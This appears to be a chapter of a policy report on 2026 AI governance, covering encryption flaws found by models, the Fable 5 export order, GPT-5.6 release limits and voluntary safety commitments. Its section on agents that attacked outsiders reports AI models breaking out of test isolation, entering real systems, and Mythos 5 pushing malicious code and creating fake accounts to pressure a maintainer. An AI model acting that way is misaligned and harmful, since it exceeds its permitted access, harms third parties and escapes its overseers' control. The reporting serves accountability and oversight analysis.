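On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

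The public had already heard a more alarming version. On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate speed-up in replacing encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. It warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The same day the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office jointly said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, since a weakness can be serious for secrets that must last for decades without putting bank accounts at immediate risk. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how bad the news was, and that the price of bitcoin fell sharply. The statements on 5 December were meant to calm people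 down.

Withholding the methods was probably right, although independent cryptographers cannot check the work without them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, had described two other attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them let other researchers check the results at little risk. The weaknesses announced in December affect cryptography that people rely on now, and repairs will be very slow, so publishing the methods would give attackers time to use them before the repairs are finished.

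That repair is to move to new encryption standards, which NIST designed to resist quantum computers using different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish earlier. In a reversal of the usual roles, private companies found the danger and a public agency already had the remedy, because it had developed the new standards for another reason.

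The case supports the visibility argument for coordination better than any other in 2026. Two competing companies volunteered a discovery that officials could not have specifically demanded, because they didn't know it existed. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA's mathematicians already knew about the weaknesses. The companies' motives are also hard to judge. Six months earlier, the Commerce Department had shown that it could force Anthropic to withdraw a model, so telling the government first was prudent as well as public-spirited. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential", but his own administration was taking credit for it.

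### AI agents that attacked outsiders

In several incidents that became public in summer 2026, AI agents went beyond the tests they were given and acted against real outsiders. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said in a report on 26 August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

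Testers working with the labs found other incidents, and Anthropic found more by searching its old records. The table draws on accounts from OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

| Incident | Who noticed | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models entered a real website during a test by Irregular, a security company | Irregular | OpenAI on 29 July; the affected parties also received notice |
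| Models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted against outsiders during a UK AISI test | UK AISI, on 28 July | OpenAI on 3 August; the public on 4 August |
| Claude models entered outside systems in four tests built by one partner | Anthropic, in later searches | The public heard of three on 30 July and read an account of all four on 9 September; Anthropic also notified the affected parties |

UK AISI began its test on 25 July and noticed unusual data transfers three days later. It stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. It then took six days to tell OpenAI, during which other testers might have been running the same models. Two of the 19 events it identified involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Mythos 5 caused most of the trouble, taking unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment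 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing by 1 October. For about two months, Britain was less able to examine the AI capabilities that worried it most. A government that seized a model and tested it alone would face the same risk, because the danger comes from running a capable model with its safeguards off. The risk might well be greater if the lab's engineers were unwilling to help.

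These accounts deserve more trust than the success stories of 2025, because the organisations that published them were admitting their own failures. A state can detect some incidents itself. UK AISI noticed the activity on its own machines without help from either lab, but only Anthropic could have searched Anthropic's records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. In August, while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it discovered transcripts that the first search had missed and found a fourth. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

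The fourth break-in happened in January 2026, so for about seven months neither the company nor any government knew about it. Reporting laws like California's would not have revealed it sooner, because their deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident. An earlier search might have, and a regulator could require labs to search their test records regularly and let an outside auditor check a sample.

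## What happened when Washington restricted AI models in 2026

The Trump administration restricted American AI labs three times in 2026. In February and March it shut Anthropic out of military work. In June it barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back a new model. Only the last two cases were about whether a model was too dangerous to release, but the first made many people suspect the government's motives in the second.

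### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's account. Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on their terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

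The two sides disagreed about who should decide what the military may do with a model. A contract that allows "any lawful use" leaves that decision to the government's own lawyers, and their answer can change if the law changes or different lawyers take over. A prohibition in the contract gives the supplier a say. People can reasonably object to a company limiting how an elected government fights, but it is also reasonable for a company to refuse to sell its product for a use it thinks the product is unfit for.

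On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", making it the first American business to be given that label, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the deadline. Sam Altman said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, but OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected. The Pentagon therefore gained a different supplier without getting Anthropic to change its terms.

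Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March. In August she found that the designation before her was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). She wrote that "the record is slim" when assessing the government's evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

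The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused in April to pause the other designation, and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the department. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought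 a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In this case, the company wanted the restriction and the government wanted it removed. Supporters of unilateral action usually picture the opposite, a cautious government restraining a reckless company. A government that can overrule a lab can remove safeguards as well as add them.

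### Amazon's warning

Relations improved in April, when Anthropic consulted US security agencies about who should get Mythos Preview, but the improvement did not last. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to The Washington Post. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a telecommunications company when asked. Even so, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released its next models.

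Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners, while Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers meant to block hacking. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

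Researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way past some of the safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

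The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of 12 June. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or take Fable 5 down, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without further details. Both sides agree that Amodei argued with officials over how serious the jailbreak was. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

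### An "is informed" letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). But Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

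The ban on foreign access covered foreign students, immigrants without permanent residence and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, because disclosure to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it therefore had to disable both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

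Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies three ways the letter went beyond earlier practice.

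- If the model itself was the controlled item, this was a first. A rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, had covered only model weights.
- The letter treated remote access as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export if no code or technology changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department that very power.
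- A rule about a few countries' spies became a ban on every foreigner, Britons and Canadians included.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice as the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, later confirmed to Congress that no other agency had formally reviewed the decision, and said that none had needed to. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. But the order ended after 18 days, so no court has decided whether the government can use its power this way.

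### Reactions in June

Security specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. By 14 June more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the evidence.

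Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself, since it had spent two months saying Mythos was too dangerous for the public. In a post that Kahn quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a company that keeps calling its product a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Girnus has a point about how the order came about, but the danger of the jailbreak depends on what it let people do, not on Anthropic's marketing.

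Allied governments took the episode as a warning about depending on American companies. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that if others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals had been using Fable 5 when it went offline (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might make labs less open with the government. His concern, which is the candour argument for coordination, was reasonable because a company that had briefed officials before its launch had just lost two products. But some months later, Anthropic and OpenAI still took their discovery of weaknesses in encryption to the government first. Murphy's warning may apply more to smaller problems that a lab could easily keep to itself.

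### Eighteen days to a new classifier

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. The talks stalled within two days. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many specialists think no developer knows how to build such safeguards.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. He wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the talks had "yielded significant progress", and he exempted Mythos 5 for an approved list of organisations and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 American institutions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that Lutnick could change it at any time. The exemption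 brought back the version with fewer safeguards first, which is odd if the jailbreak was the main concern but makes more sense if officials cared most about who had access.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). When the classifier blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

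How these filters work helps explain the argument over the flaw. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. It adds a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter still gets nothing of value. Anthropic says Amazon's technique reached only the margin. The new classifier extends the filter to cover it, so it interrupts more people doing routine coding and debugging.

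Anthropic also made promises. Lutnick's letter lists three: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own, more specific list, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, engineers to work beside the testers, computing power for government research, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Some of this already existed, since Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years.

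Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. He gave no criteria for doing so and no procedure for notice or appeal, as the law firm Spencer Fane pointed out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It also noted that customers had no part in any of this, although the dispute had interrupted their businesses.

### GPT-5.6

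While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing one of similar ability. The White House's cyber and science policy offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

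OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented over Mythos 5, the company released the model to about 20 partners, and Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the request but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

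CAISI tested the model over the next 11 days, while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. By 7 July the administration had cleared the model for release, a source told Axios, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He had an incentive to praise an administration that had just cleared his product, and the public does not know what the changes were.

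### Comparing the order and the request

The two cases are close enough to compare on the five tests.

| Test | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the danger found? | Amazon found a jailbreak within days of release, after official testers had missed it. Its seriousness is in dispute | CAISI tested before wide release. OpenAI made changes but did not list them |
| How fast is it fixed? | Offline within five hours of the letter, with a new classifier by day 18 | Most people never had the unrevised model. Wide release came after 13 days |
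| What does it cost legitimate users? | Everyone lost both models. Approved American institutions waited two weeks for Mythos 5, the public 19 days for Fable 5 | The public waited 13 days for something it had not yet had |
| Does the good behaviour last? | Anthropic made continuing commitments, and Lutnick can reimpose controls | OpenAI promised to help design a repeatable process |
| Can the public hold anyone to account? | Lutnick signed an order, but did not publish it or the evidence | Nobody signed an order, and the White House denies giving permission |

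The request was less disruptive, because it held back a new model instead of withdrawing one that people had started to use, and OpenAI could plan for the delay. It probably did better on speed too, although the two companies may not have had equally difficult repairs to make. There is too little public information to say which approach did better on the first test.

Cooperation does not explain all of this. OpenAI had seen the government pull a competitor's product two weeks earlier, and it was on much better terms with the administration than that competitor was. Timing also helped, because the model was not yet on sale when officials made their request. They could have asked the same of Anthropic before 9 June, since they already knew that its release was coming.

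### Did the order force the repair?

The administration's defenders can argue that Anthropic could have fixed the problem all along but needed the order to make it do so. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and officials then spent hours asking the company to act. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. Eighteen days after the order, it had a better classifier, a team assigned to the government's priorities and an agreement to share problems faster. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the report.

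Anthropic's first public account supports this a little. On 12 June, the company described a demonstration that had found "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic was under pressure and had left out the least flattering detail, though the omission may not have mattered much because every model it tested could write the same code.

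On the opposing reading, the order itself only switched the models off. Anthropic's engineers trained the classifier that repaired them, CAISI's researchers tested it, and Amazon helped review the evidence. All three could have done the same work without the order. The government also allowed little time for a voluntary repair, since Fable 5 had been out for only three days. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes to fix the model or withdraw it, which is too short to train and test a classifier, so withdrawal was the only real option. OpenAI had repaired the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, without any threat.

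But OpenAI agreed that those flaws were serious, while Anthropic disagreed about this one, so the comparison with ordinary joint testing is too simple. When a lab and its testers agree that something is dangerous, the lab has its own reasons to fix it, so pressure matters when they disagree. The order probably produced a repair that Anthropic would otherwise have made later or not at all.

It is less clear that the repair justified an 18-day shutdown. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts did not think Fable 5 had been largely unprotected before the repair. Officials could also have set a deadline of several days, or asked Anthropic to extend its filter temporarily and accept more false alarms. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid includes many such intermediate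 steps, but Lutnick had an export ban available and went from telephone calls to imposing it in an afternoon.

### Was the flaw unusual?

Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If so, cutting off Fable 5 took almost no capability away from attackers. Moussouris's reading of the report supports this, although it was Anthropic that showed it to her.

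Officials were concerned about what the model could do if someone got past its filter. One told Axios that they did not see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. If Amazon's researchers could get past the filter for one task within days, officials could not know that afternoon how much further someone else might get. Anthropic and the government could both be right, because Anthropic's evidence covered what the jailbreak had already produced, while the government was worried about what it might lead to. Eighteen days later, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. This is only weak evidence that the worry was exaggerated, because the model was offline for nearly all of that time and few people could have found one.

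The government has not published the analysis that would help settle this. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and referred questions about it to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). Jassy called on Thursday and Lutnick's letter went out on Friday afternoon, so any evaluation of Amazon's finding was quick. The NSA's earlier concerns may have mattered more. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, which, if true, would make the order much easier to defend. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

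The harm done by the shutdown is just as uncertain. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but for only three days, so probably few had come to depend on it, and they could still use its older models. Defenders lost more, because nothing else matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws. The size of their loss depends on whether they would have repaired the flaws they found. Volunteers who maintain open-source software already had more reports than they could handle, so a two-week pause probably changed little for them. Large companies that patch their own products had more to lose. No public estimate covers either group, or the foreign business that American labs may lose.

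The order also did not address the model's own conduct. In late July, less than a month after its return, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI's test. A classifier that blocks customers' requests for help with hacking does not prevent the model from taking such actions itself.

### Is a request voluntary after a ban?

The White House maintains that OpenAI was free to decide for itself whether to release GPT-5.6. When Axios reported the green light for the model, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the no-licensing clause of Executive Order 14409 (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

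Other officials have described it differently. Lutnick spoke to Altman two days before the limited release because he wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Techopedia relays a report that he warned Altman not to release it publicly without approval. In July, a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next lab come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer ignores the executive order's process, according to S&P Global.

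Part of what OpenAI did was voluntary, if the test is whether a lab could refuse and stay in business. According to Axios' source, it had been showing the administration its new model since before the order against Anthropic, so the early briefings and previews were probably its own choice. Restricting the launch to 20 customers was less voluntary. OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the arrangement but accepted it as "the strongest path to broader availability", much as a company would describe getting a permit. It could have refused and survived, but it had just seen that refusing would probably mean losing the product altogether.

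Ayres and Braithwaite recommend some pressure of this kind, and a request backed by a credible threat can be better for everyone than carrying out the threat. OpenAI still launched, the government got its tests, and the public waited less than two weeks. But OpenAI did not know what standard it had to meet, and outsiders still cannot tell whether it met one.

Informal requests also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. OpenAI told customers the government had asked for the delay, and the government said the decision was OpenAI's. A customer who lost money had no order to challenge, whereas Legion LegalTech could at least sue over Lutnick's letter. Proposals to let courts review restrictions on models would not apply to a case like GPT-5.6 unless they also covered requests.

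By September, Lutnick said the administration trusted Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," he told Axios in *Lutnick* (2026). "They're back on the right side." Neither he nor the company has published the full terms of his request.

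## Do companies keep voluntary safety promises?

Anthropic made its promises to Lutnick while its newest public model was under a ban. AI companies made most of their other promises to governments without such a threat. They have usually kept the promises that demanded little of them and were easy for outsiders to check. The public knows much less about the more demanding promises that only insiders can check, and the available evidence is not encouraging. Nuclear power, chemicals and aviation have much longer records. Voluntary schemes worked well in two of those industries, but in both, companies that broke their promises stood to lose more than their credibility.

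### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have employees and outsiders red-team their models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish their models' capabilities and limits, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

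The text set no penalties and put nobody in charge of checking compliance. Its promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, which left out GPT-4 and its rivals. Within days, the companies kept one easily verified promise, which was to set up or join a body for sharing safety practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July. Its members took until March 2025 to agree on sharing information about flaws and threats.

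Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators worded directly from the text, which left less room for their own opinions. For example, one indicator for the commitment on harms to society was whether a company advances AI safety research. A company earned a point when the researchers found public documents showing that it met an indicator.

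The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, which can differ from conduct. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it scores zero, though some silence is sensible because a detailed description of the defences would help a thief. A company can also publish a good policy and then ignore it. OpenAI, the top scorer, seems to have had this kind of problem in 2026. Duball relays a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about model security months before its models broke into Hugging Face.

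The low score for protecting weights probably reflects the companies' conduct as well. Belfield's account of the labs' weak security in 2024 supports this. Good security is expensive and customers can't see it, so a company loses little in the short run by falling behind. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish verifiable accounts of how they meet each commitment.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

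At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more precise promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If the company could not keep a model below that level, it would not develop or deploy it. Four more companies joined later.

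Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published safety policies in the ten days before the Paris summit, so the public deadline seems to have prompted them to publish. METR, an independent evaluator, counted 12 companies with such policies in 2025, or 60% of the signatories. xAI at first published only a draft. It said it would publish a final version within three months but took six, and released its Grok 4 model in the meantime.

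Companies find it harder to follow a safety framework than to publish one, particularly when a launch is due. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish even a short safety report. That August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company in a letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied this, and the letter was the only consequence it faced. There is no sign that the delay hurt anyone, but people need a safety report before they start relying on a model.

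Companies sometimes keep a promise late. In November 2023, Britain announced that leading labs would let its new institute test models before release. By April 2024, according to Politico, only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to that access. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic were giving British testers much deeper access.

The most demanding Seoul promise is to abandon a model whose risks the company cannot control. Outsiders have almost no way to check whether a company keeps this promise, because each company decides for itself which risks are "intolerable". Labs do sometimes make expensive decisions without being ordered to. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it only to selected defenders, which presumably cost the company sales. But one lab's decision about one model gives little reason to expect the same from a lab that is short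 of money or behind its rivals.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is the most ambitious American attempt to make voluntary safety promises work. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. It is two pages long, including the signature page (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four layers of control.

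1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
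4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Banks have a similar structure, in which risk managers check the traders, auditors check the risk managers and directors oversee them all. This gives staff several ways to get bad news to the top. At an AI lab, an engineer whose manager ignores a warning could take it to the internal team, and the outside auditor could ask how it was handled. If OpenAI's staff had security concerns that executives dismissed, a structure like this might have helped.

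The wording of the audit promise is weak. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text, which calls for auditors to assess whether controls are "operating as intended". The company decides how its controls are intended to operate, so an auditor could truthfully report that a feeble control works as designed. California's law has the same gap, since it holds companies to frameworks they write themselves.

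The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's board, and the four layers include no promise to show them to the government or the public. Directors are also less independent at some companies than at others. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace a director who opposes him.

Much of the first layer already existed. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the leading labs had such guardrails and that they sometimes failed. For example, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. The external audit and the board committee require more of companies, because both give people outside the engineering teams a reason to look for failures.

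### "Morally binding"

The Joint Commitment contains no penalty and names nobody to enforce it. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as "a statement of principles". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports Trump's theory that a serious failure would threaten a company's survival, so the companies will end up "policing each other". The text does leave room for binding rules later: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

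Trump's theory has some merit. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, and Duball notes that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to avoid a scandal. But fear of ruin, like fear of fines, is weakest as a deterrent against the disasters that would do the public the most harm.

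In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the arrangement "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. By contrast, Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the "only way" to reduce the risks is through legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. The public seems closer to Pascal. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

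Trump assigned the follow-up to a group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it, but it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October it told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December it agreed the first dates with the six companies, which Stan lists.

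| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for building technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for these safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the independent directors to check whether the company is complying |

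These dates improve on the September text, and the experience of Seoul suggests that most of the companies will meet them. But the auditors will arrive a month before the standards are due, so they may have little to audit at first. The companies have not yet agreed when any audit must finish.

Companies keep making new promises. In early December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements about keeping AI "human-centred". According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III had called in Scotland two months earlier. When a company signs several overlapping documents, it is harder for outsiders to track what it has promised to whom.

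### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

The best evidence that an industry can police itself comes from American nuclear power. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Utilities feared that another accident anywhere would close all their plants, and that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO is titled *Hostages of Each Other*.

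About every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each US nuclear plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes staff on loan from other utilities, whose experience makes them hard to fool. They watch people work, interview them and grade the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but at an annual meeting it shows the industry's chief executives how the plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

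The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a reactor down, backs up the nuclear industry's efforts to police itself. That backing mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, had criticised the management for years and achieved very little. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the utility's directors that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, which helped to force out the company's two most senior executives soon afterwards.

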